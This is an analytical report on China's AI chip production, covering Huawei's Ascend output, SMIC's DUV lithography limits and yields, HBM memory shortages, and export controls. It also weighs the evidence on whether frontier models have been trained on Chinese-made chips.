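China's output of accelerators is growing fast but is far below what its developers want, and it is unlikely to match American output before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. About a third of Huawei's accelerators depend on memory that it stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. Memory seems to be the tightest constraint for now, followed closely by SMIC's capacity to make processor dies.

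### Printing fine patterns without EUV

The smallest line a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on how wide a cone of light its lens can focus (the numerical aperture):

smallest line ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor k reflects how well the factory controls the process, and in practice it can't go much below 0.27. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and "immersion", which means putting water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture to 1.35. That gives 0.27 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 39 nanometres, close to the limit of 38 given in The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can print lines of about 13 nanometres in one exposure.

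Despite the name, the finest lines in a 7-nanometre process are about 20 nanometres wide. That is still too fine for a single DUV exposure, so SMIC makes the layers with such lines using several exposures, which takes longer. According to SoylentNews, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for a similar process.

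The method also ruins more chips, because every exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the last. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until 2030, since SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. David Dai of Bernstein, a broker, thinks Chinese chipmakers are already "not able to shrink any more" with the machines they have.

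TechInsights analysts took apart a Huawei phone whose processor was made with the N+3 process and found that the process worked. But in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), they judged N+3 unsuitable for data-centre AI chips because too few of the large dies they require would work. Huawei is still using N+3 for its Ascend 950, with smaller dies.

### Why Huawei shrank its dies

If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is

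yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI starts from Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 mm², and assumes that 70% of these dies work. Then D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die, near the largest size possible, has a yield of e^(−0.26 × 8), or about 12%.

| Die | Area | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² |
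|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (one of two dies) | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (one of two dies) | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% |

These illustrations fit the few reported figures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, SMIC's yield on the largest dies it makes for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, is about 20%. Some faulty dies can be sold as slower products, so the usable share may be higher.

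The table helps explain why Huawei chose to make its new Ascend 950 less powerful than the older 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make good AI chips. At the yields above, a working pair of 910C dies uses about 7,500 mm² of wafer, counting the dies that fail, while a pair of 950 dies uses about 2,300 mm². The 950 has two-thirds of the 910C's arithmetic output, so SMIC gets more than twice as much computing power from each wafer by making the weaker chip.

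Huawei's plans face the same limit. It wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as powerful as the 950. If density rises by only 20%, then without a better circuit design or a faster clock, the 970 would need 4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as much silicon, and SMIC would get correspondingly fewer chips out of each wafer.

### China's own lithography machines

A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun mass-producing immersion DUV lithography machines, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* (July 2026). The company aims to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, but some critical components still come from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026).

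A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected Chinese immersion DUV machines capable of 7-nanometre production to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Its report, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, based the timeline on ASML's history. The Shanghai news doesn't yet contradict that forecast, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents it as an embarrassment. Five machines don't amount to commercial scale, and nobody has published how fast or how accurately they work. By comparison, ASML's current flagship handles 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware.

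SMIC has been testing another Chinese machine, from a firm called Yuliangsheng, since September 2025. Tom's Hardware compares it to a model that ASML designed in 2008 for 32-nanometre chips. Analysts at the bank UBS now expect China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). That would be well before the mid-2030s, though the machines may still not make AI chips at a good yield.

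EUV is further off. Chinese engineers, some of them formerly at ASML, finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips when Jacobs described it in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. UBS considers a production EUV machine unlikely within a decade. The mirrors are among the hardest parts. Zeiss, ASML's German supplier, takes months to make and align them.

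### Controls on chipmaking tools

The controls have done much more to limit how finely SMIC can print than how many machines it can buy. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and since January 2024 the Dutch government has also blocked its 2000-series DUV machines, according to the South China Morning Post's *Updated US export controls could cover ASML's workhorse machine*. The older 1980 series can also make 7-nanometre chips, though slowly, and the rules bar its sale only to particular companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP complained in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that Chinese firms were buying such machines aggressively.

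Nick Brown of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories have 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as at the end of 2023.

Slow coordination between allies also helped Chinese buyers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 study by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American rules six months late or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies rushed to order years' worth of equipment. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Dutch and Japanese engineers are still allowed to service advanced machines in Chinese factories,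 which American firms can't do.

Even so, the controls slow SMIC down, because a production line needs many kinds of machine. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that some equipment it had bought early might stand idle for the year because the supporting equipment hadn't arrived. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports this alongside the government's aim to raise 7- and 5-nanometre production from under 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 within one to two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030. Those targets look very optimistic when SMIC is still waiting for the equipment it needs to use some of the machines it has already bought.

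Congress is considering a much tougher law, the MATCH Act. It would ban immersion DUV sales to all of China and bar foreign engineers from supplying or servicing five named Chinese companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. In early December 2026, Congress was about to decide whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

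Brown makes the best quantitative case for the law. He calculates that even if China used every DUV machine it has to make AI chips, it would reach only about a tenth of American output through 2035. If it keeps importing 90 of the machines a year, it could approach parity within a decade, although that also requires American growth to slow and Beijing to give AI chips priority. He assumes China will learn to make the other tools itself, which favors China.

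According to an Economist article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, the law would do little to slow China and would push it to develop its own machines faster. Local suppliers' share of China's tool market has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. But even if the Shanghai company's 25 machines by the end of 2027 worked as well as ASML's, they would replace less than four months of imports. A ban would therefore hurt China for some years before Chinese machines could make up for the lost imports.

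A ban on selling DUV machines to China would not hurt immediately. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that China's memory makers have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion. A ban on servicing would act faster, since yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers. The bill also depends on the cooperation of the Dutch government, which has rejected it.

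### Memory

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is good at making the flat dies that go into HBM but has trouble stacking them. Each die has thousands of tiny vertical connections, and one bad connection or misaligned layer can spoil the whole stack. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* reports a yield of 25–30% for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, with about 80% of stacks failing final approval.

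Small differences in yield per layer compound over a whole stack. If every layer has the same chance of success, a 27% yield on an eight-layer stack means 85% per layer, since 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27. SK Hynix, the market leader, gets about 70% on the newer HBM3E, which would mean about 96% per layer for a stack of the same height.

CXMT also plans to start making small quantities of HBM3E by the end of 2026, although only 20–30% of it is usable. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, CXMT's HBM3E performs more like SK Hynix's previous generation. The shortage is severe enough that buyers will take the memory anyway, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers have raised their chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs have risen.

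CXMT has plenty of capacity, with three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. But its profit comes from ordinary memory, and the gross margin on its main business was almost 85% in the first half of 2026. CXMT gives up some of that profit with each wafer it moves to HBM, most of which fails testing, so the speed of the switch probably depends on government pressure as well as engineering. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* concluded in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

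Huawei has relied on foreign HBM. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced a ban on selling it to China, but companies had until the end of the month to comply, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks before the deadline. In all, China accumulated about 13 million stacks. Each 910C uses eight, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

Huawei's other solution is to do without HBM. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950DT has fast memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the older 910C's, and is probably a relative of LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops. CXMT already makes LPDDR in quantity.

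The slower memory matters most in decode, when the model generates its reply. Suppose a chip has to read 40 gigabytes of parameters for each token. At 4 terabytes a second it can do this 100 times a second, but at 1.6 terabytes a second it can do it only 40 times, however fast its processor is. Memory speed matters less in prefill, when the model processes the prompt, because the chip can use each parameter on many tokens at once. Selling the 950PR for prefill therefore lets Huawei save its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

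Epoch AI infers the type of memory partly from what CXMT could supply and partly from a purported photograph, in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Tom's Hardware describes it as HBM, and Huawei has called it a proprietary HBM. The low bandwidth makes Epoch AI's reading more convincing, but nobody outside Huawei seems to have confirmed which type it is.

### The foreign parts in the Ascend 910C

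Huawei's 910C accelerator made China look more self-sufficient than it was. Investigators who took one apart found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, none of which Huawei was supposed to be able to buy.

Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after this was discovered and says it followed the rules.

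By a rough count, TSMC's dies alone could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Those chips needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if packaging ruined a fifth of them. SMIC certainly made some Ascend dies too, but the shipment figures are little help in estimating how many. McGuire suspected that few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs came from SMIC.

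So Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 depended largely on access to foreign factories, through routes that have since narrowed. The Ascend 950 is a much better test of domestic fabrication capacity. But Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still gets network switches and ordinary data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies, which frees SMIC's lines to make Ascends.

### Epoch AI's model of Huawei

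Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by working out how many chips each source of memory can support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese firm | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
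| Total | | 1.5 million |

A 950 has about half the arithmetic output of an H100 and a 910C about three-quarters, which brings Huawei's total to 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as powerful, and produces 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the end of the model's range most favourable to Huawei, the share is 6%.

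The total of 1.5 million is more reliable than its breakdown. It matches what Huawei expected, according to the Wall Street Journal, and fits the 572,000 that IDC counted in the first half of the year. The smuggling figure is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high, because CXMT started production so late.

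The model then estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it, and all of XMC's HBM output, which is a tenth of CXMT's. Nvidia is assumed to get 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% after that.

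In this scenario Huawei's output grows to about 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million. Epoch AI breaks down the gap into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it attaches to each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei (Chinese HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
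| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The third row is the product of the first two (73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 and 11 × 9 ≈ 100). Almost all of the disadvantage in 2026 comes from a lack of memory. By 2028 China has much more memory, but Nvidia's chips have improved so much that the total gap only halves. More HBM would still help Huawei in 2028, though each gigabyte would add far less computing power than it would for Nvidia.

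The factor of 9 is the least certain number in the model because it depends on a chip that Nvidia hasn't finished designing. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra will have 256 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia originally announced about a terabyte. With four times as much memory per chip, the factor would fall to a little over 2 and the total gap to about 25 times, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, which stays above 20.

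The domestic case also leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese. If SMIC makes all the 950 dies, Huawei's domestic output in 2026 is closer to 990,000 chips and 500,000 H100e, or about 2% of Nvidia's output. That is four times the figure for chips with Chinese HBM, and it is a fairer measure of what China can make if buyers can use chips with slow memory.

Huawei would remain well behind Nvidia even under very favourable assumptions. If it smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's. If China raised its HBM production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei might make 12–18 million H100e in 2030. That would transform China's supply, but it would still be only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

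### Memory or wafers?

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that memory, not SMIC, was limiting Huawei. They noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the rules on HBM but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC. They predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. This prediction looks wrong for Huawei's total output but roughly right for chips with HBM. Epoch AI puts those at 750,000, including chips with smuggled memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei then used it in half its output.

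Others see SMIC as the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. But most of SMIC's business is in older processes, so the company-wide figure doesn't show that its 7-nanometre lines are full.

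To make 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year, Huawei would need an estimated 60,000 wafers, or 5,000 a month. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm². At a 35% yield, 50 of them work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s.

Estimates of China's advanced capacity are much higher than that, but they differ enormously:

- Morgan Stanley put it at about 8,000 wafers a month last year, even counting 12-nanometre processes, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*.
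- Nikkei's sources said under 20,000 for 7 and 5 nanometres.
- SemiAnalysis forecast 45,000 by the end of 2025 and 60,000 by the end of 2026.

If SemiAnalysis is right, SMIC could make many times the wafers Huawei's Ascends need, and memory is clearly the limit. By Morgan Stanley's estimate, however, the Ascends would need more than half of China's advanced wafers, with phone processors and a dozen other chip designers competing for the rest. Wafers would then be scarce too, especially for makers of chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory instead of HBM and so depend more on SMIC's capacity than on the supply of HBM.

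UBS names both HBM and advanced foundry capacity as bottlenecks. It expects supply to be tightest in 2026 and 2027 and to ease from 2028, according to etnet's *瑞銀證券：中國國產AI加速卡市場2030年或達約2萬億元* (2026). HBM is probably still the tighter constraint for Huawei, because even the lowest wafer estimate covers its current output, but the supply of Chinese HBM doesn't.

### Market share and total compute

Forecasts of China's self-sufficiency sound far more optimistic than Epoch AI's model. UBS expects Chinese companies to supply 83% of the country's accelerators in 2027 and 88% in 2028, according to UDN's *瑞銀：陸AI晶片規模將暴衝 本土廠商明年市占率超過八成*. TrendForce expects nearly 90% as early as 2026.

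Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market can rise simply because imports stop, so a higher share doesn't show that China has enough chips. TrendForce, cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, expects shipments of Chinese high-end chips to grow by 83% in 2026 while their share doubles from 45% to 90%. For every 100 chips sold in China in 2025, 45 were Chinese. In 2026 there would be 45 × 1.83 ≈ 82 Chinese chips, and if these are 90% of the market, the whole market is about 91 chips, 9% fewer than in 2025.

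Chinese buyers bought about 2 million accelerators in the first half of 2026, the same pace as in 2025, while domestic chipmakers' share rose from 41% to 64%, according to IDC counts reported in World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. The combined computing power of these purchases probably still rose, because Huawei's chips replaced many of Nvidia's deliberately weakened H20s.

CFR's estimates are of total compute. In McGuire's middle case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, while its output falls from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1%. He also doubled all the production figures, which he considered very aggressive, and Huawei's output came to 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

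His aggressive case for 2025 was 800,000 chips, which is now Epoch AI's central estimate. The US Commerce Department had estimated 200,000. Outsiders have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei can produce, at least while it had foreign parts to use. But the conclusion about computing power barely changed, because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful and improving faster. The agreement between CFR and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps.

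UBS is more optimistic about volume as well as share. It expects Chinese shipments to rise from 1.7 million in 2025 to 5.5 million in 2028 and 10.4 million in 2030. If every chip shipped in 2028 matched Huawei's planned Ascend 960, which should be about as powerful as an H100, the total would be 5.5 million H100e. That is about 5–6% of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia alone, and UBS itself thinks China would still be 20–30% short of demand.

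The two forecasts are hard to reconcile fully. Huawei made about 45% of Chinese accelerators in the first half of 2026. The same share of UBS's 5.5 million would be about 2.5 million chips, but in Epoch AI's model China makes only enough HBM for about 1 million in 2028. UBS must be expecting faster progress at CXMT, more smuggled memory or many more chips that don't use HBM. The last is quite plausible given what Huawei did in 2026, although its published roadmap includes no such chips after the 950PR.

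### Stacking processors after 2030

Huawei's long-term plan for getting past SMIC's density limit is to stack circuits vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Engineers split a circuit between two dies and bond one on top of the other, joining their copper contacts directly. Signals can then travel a short distance between the dies instead of a long route across one, which saves time and power.

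Huawei is trying folded chip designs first in phone processors. It reports that its 2026 Kirin chip, with two partly folded layers, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint. The chip can use 41% less power or run at a 13% higher peak clock speed, but not both. The first folded Ascend should come in 2030, and Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

Large AI dies are much harder to stack than phone dies. If 70% of phone dies work and the factory bonds them untested, both layers work in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of stacks. For 800 mm² dies with a 12% yield, the figure is between 1 and 2%. Huawei can avoid most of that loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but bonding itself will ruin some. An Ascend also gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and the heat from one layer has to escape through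 or around the other.

China has a reasonable chance of making this work eventually. Its companies have decades of experience in packaging, and YMTC, a memory maker, already bonds dies this way. American rules don't restrict most bonding machines, but they do restrict the equipment that fills vertical connections with metal. Huawei would need that equipment to stack three or more layers, and Epoch AI thinks the 1.4-nanometre target requires at least three.

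Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, which would give them over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Huawei's Ascend 970, due the same year, will have about 137 million.

Stacking also makes a chip more compact but doesn't reduce the silicon it needs. A chip with two full layers needs twice the wafer area of a chip with one, and more when some of the bonding fails. Unless China has its own EUV machines by then, SMIC will have to print both layers with DUV, using multiple exposures.

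## Can frontier models be trained on Chinese-made chips?

Chinese-made chips can train large language models, but nobody has yet shown that they can train one at the frontier. Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter model on its own Ascend chips in 2025 and published the details. Stronger claims since then, about Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, rest on press reports or an executive's remark. Chinese laboratories still mostly pretrain on Nvidia chips when they can get them, even if they run models for customers on Chinese chips.

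### Why training is harder than serving

A company that serves a finished model runs many copies of it, each on a small group of chips. If one group fails, the software sends its requests to another. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, takes a similar approach in reinforcement learning, a part of training in which some servers only generate practice attempts. *GLM-5* (2026), the company's technical report on its model of that name, describes a system that drops any failed server and retries its work on another.

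Slow or faulty chips disrupt pretraining much more, because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step and one slow chip holds up all the others. When a chip fails, the run usually stops, reloads its last saved state and repeats the work done since then.

Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. A group of 64 chips serving customers has a failure about once a month, but a training run on 20,000 chips has one about every two hours. A developer that replaces each H100 with two Ascend 950s can expect twice as many failures, even if each Ascend 950 is as reliable as an H100.

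Interruptions slow training on Nvidia's chips too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into useful training, for a pretraining run on Nvidia B300s. It was 21% while the run was steady but 18% after counting the slow start that followed each restart, reducing output by about a seventh.

### CUDA and CANN

Developers program Nvidia's chips with software called CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, was first released in 2018. Both include a library for moving data between chips and a library of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, as fast as a particular chip allows. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a more convenient toolkit, and an adapter passes PyTorch's operations to CANN's kernels.

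*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, needs a separate version for Huawei's chips. That version rewrites large parts of the original and supports only some of the features available with CUDA. Developers therefore still run into gaps in Huawei's software when serving models, which is easier than training them.

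A single faulty kernel can ruin a training run. Z.ai's engineers found that some fast routines for selecting the most relevant earlier tokens did not always give the same output for the same input. With those routines, the model got drastically worse after a few steps of reinforcement learning. Switching to a slower standard routine solved the problem. One of the faulty routines was written for CUDA, so mature software has these problems too, but many more developers have already found them and worked out fixes.

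Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to feedback from leading AI companies, which push its chips to their limits. Nvidia uses the problems they find to improve both CUDA and its next chips. Chinese laboratories could give Huawei similar feedback, and DeepSeek has started to. In September 2026 it described new tools for programming Huawei's Ascend chips in TileLang, a language that also works with Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips. According to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026), the two companies tuned the tools on a system of 128 Ascend 950s.

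Huawei has also changed the chip to make it easier to program. Earlier Ascends apply each instruction to a whole row of numbers, and programmers have to arrange their data to fit this. The 950 also supports CUDA's approach, in which a programmer writes the code for one item and the chip runs many copies of it at once. Supporting it takes up space on the die that Huawei could have used for more arithmetic.

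### Linking more weak chips

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them with fast links. Epoch AI compares Huawei's systems with Nvidia's racks. The last column below is the number of chips multiplied by the approximate strength of each one.

| System | Chips | Speed of each chip's link | Total arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 terabytes a second | 180 H100e |
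| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 384 | 0.4 terabytes a second | 300 H100e |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD (due late 2026) | 8,192 | 1.0 terabytes a second, into a shared network | 4,100 H100e |

The CloudMatrix has more total computing power than Nvidia's rack, but ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts its price at about $8 million, compared with $2.6 million for Nvidia's, and says it uses four times as much electricity. In China, the extra electricity is a smaller problem than needing five times as many chips.

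Adding chips speeds up the calculations but not the communication between chips. Suppose that in each training step, 1,000 strong chips spend 8 seconds calculating and 2 seconds exchanging data. Chips half as fast would need 16 seconds to calculate, so the developer uses 2,000 of them to bring that back to 8 seconds. If exchanging data among twice as many chips takes 4 seconds, each step lasts 12 seconds instead of 10, and training runs at 83% of the original speed.

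In Nvidia's rack and in the CloudMatrix, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build a network like that for 8,192 chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data travelling between distant chips passes through several shared connections, any of which can become congested. The 1 terabyte a second in the table is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and Huawei hasn't published how much of that data can reach distant chips each second.

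The large systems especially suit mixture-of-experts models, which can spread their experts over hundreds of chips so that each chip stores and runs only a few. Huawei says most of the messages this requires are tiny, which makes slow links less of a handicap. Epoch AI thinks good engineering could narrow the gap with Nvidia in practice, but says there isn't enough evidence from real workloads to assume the gap closes.

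### The training record

A claim that a model was "trained on Chinese chips" can mean that its developers used the chips for pretraining, for the shorter training stages that follow, or only to run the finished model.

| Model | Chinese chips | What they did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascends | All of the training | Technical report |
| DeepSeek R2 | Ascends | Training that never finished | Press reports |
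| DeepSeek V4 | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Later training, by another team | Shenzhen government |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Ascends | All of the training, supposedly | Press reports |
| Alibaba's next Qwen | Alibaba's own | Training, stage not specified | Chief executive |
| DeepSeek V5 | Ascend 950s | Pretraining, planned or under way | Unnamed sources |
| JuZhou 1.0, an image generator | 224 Hygon accelerators | All of the training | Technical report |
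| Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash | 100,000, makers not named | Serving | Z.ai |

Huawei's model is the best-documented case. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that utilisation rose from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30% on 6,000. The engineers raised it by exchanging data while the chips were still calculating, using scarce memory better and spreading the work of the model's expert subnetworks more evenly. Training speed rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens a second. The extra chips account for a factor of 1.5 and the better software for a factor of 1.6.

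The Ascends ran at 30% utilisation and Nvidia's B300s at 21%, but utilisation is a share of a chip's peak output, and the Ascends' peak is much lower. They appear to have been 910Bs, which have about a third of an H100's peak arithmetic output. At these rates, each B300 did nearly five times as much useful work as each Ascend.

DeepSeek's V3 is a better comparison, because it is about the same size as Huawei's model. At 1.46 million tokens a second, Huawei's cluster would need 117 days, or about 17 million chip-hours, to process V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s. The 910B's slower arithmetic explains about half of this sixfold difference. Much of the rest probably comes from V3's use of 8-bit arithmetic, which even the newer 910C doesn't support directly.

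Huawei says its model performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1, which was then four months old. So Huawei's Ascend chips could train a good model in 2025, although the training cluster was equivalent to only about 2,000 H100s.

DeepSeek had a much worse experience with R2. Even with help from engineers Huawei sent, it couldn't complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Pangu may have gone better because Huawei designed it around the Ascend chip. Huawei's engineers simulated about 10,000 designs and picked one whose matrices divided neatly into the blocks that an Ascend processes. DeepSeek would have wanted to train the design its researchers thought best, and a general-purpose training chip has to be able to do that.

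In June 2026, a team led by Huawei adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4, a model that DeepSeek had already trained, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This shows that Huawei's Ascend chips can handle later training on a very large model, but not which chips DeepSeek used for pretraining. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported at the time that Chinese chips were doing well at inference but struggling with training.

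Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* describes GLM-5.2 as "purportedly" trained entirely on Ascend chips. If so, it would be the most impressive case. The site also argues that American sanctions have left Z.ai with no other source of chips, but sanctioned companies can still buy smuggled ones.

The claim is at least physically plausible. Z.ai trained the earlier GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, on 28.5 trillion tokens. If GLM-5.2 needed the same amount of text, 10,000 Ascend chips running at the speed Huawei reached with Pangu could process it in about four and a half months. Z.ai reportedly has several clusters of that size. But that run would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, so it wouldn't show that Ascend chips can handle the largest runs.

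The GLM-5 report doesn't settle which chips Z.ai trained on. It says that engineers adapted the model, from kernels to serving software, to run on seven Chinese chip platforms, but that doesn't show the model was trained on them. The report also compares the speed of a CUDA routine with that of the routine that replaced it in reinforcement learning, which suggests that Z.ai did at least some of its reinforcement learning on Nvidia chips. GLM-5.3 adds no evidence about pretraining, because it reuses GLM-5.2's base model, as SemiAnalysis notes.

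Even less is known about Alibaba's training. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training the next generation of Qwen on in-house chips. ChinaTalk's April count put each Alibaba chip at about 15% of an H100's computing power. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need almost 200,000 such chips. Alibaba could be using newer chips, training a smaller model or using its own chips for only some of the work.

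There is less evidence about training on other Chinese chips. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes extensive work with the hardware supplier's engineers to make training on Hygon accelerators reliable. Communication between servers was already a significant burden at 224 chips, far fewer than are used to train frontier models.

"Day 0" support means that a chip can run a model on the day the model is released. More than ten Chinese chipmakers had products ready to run SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on the day it came out in November, according to the Global Times (2026). That is useful to customers but doesn't show how SenseTime trained the model. Similarly, GLM-5.3-Flash processed 62 trillion tokens in a trial on Chinese chips, which is an impressive feat of serving but doesn't show how the model was trained.

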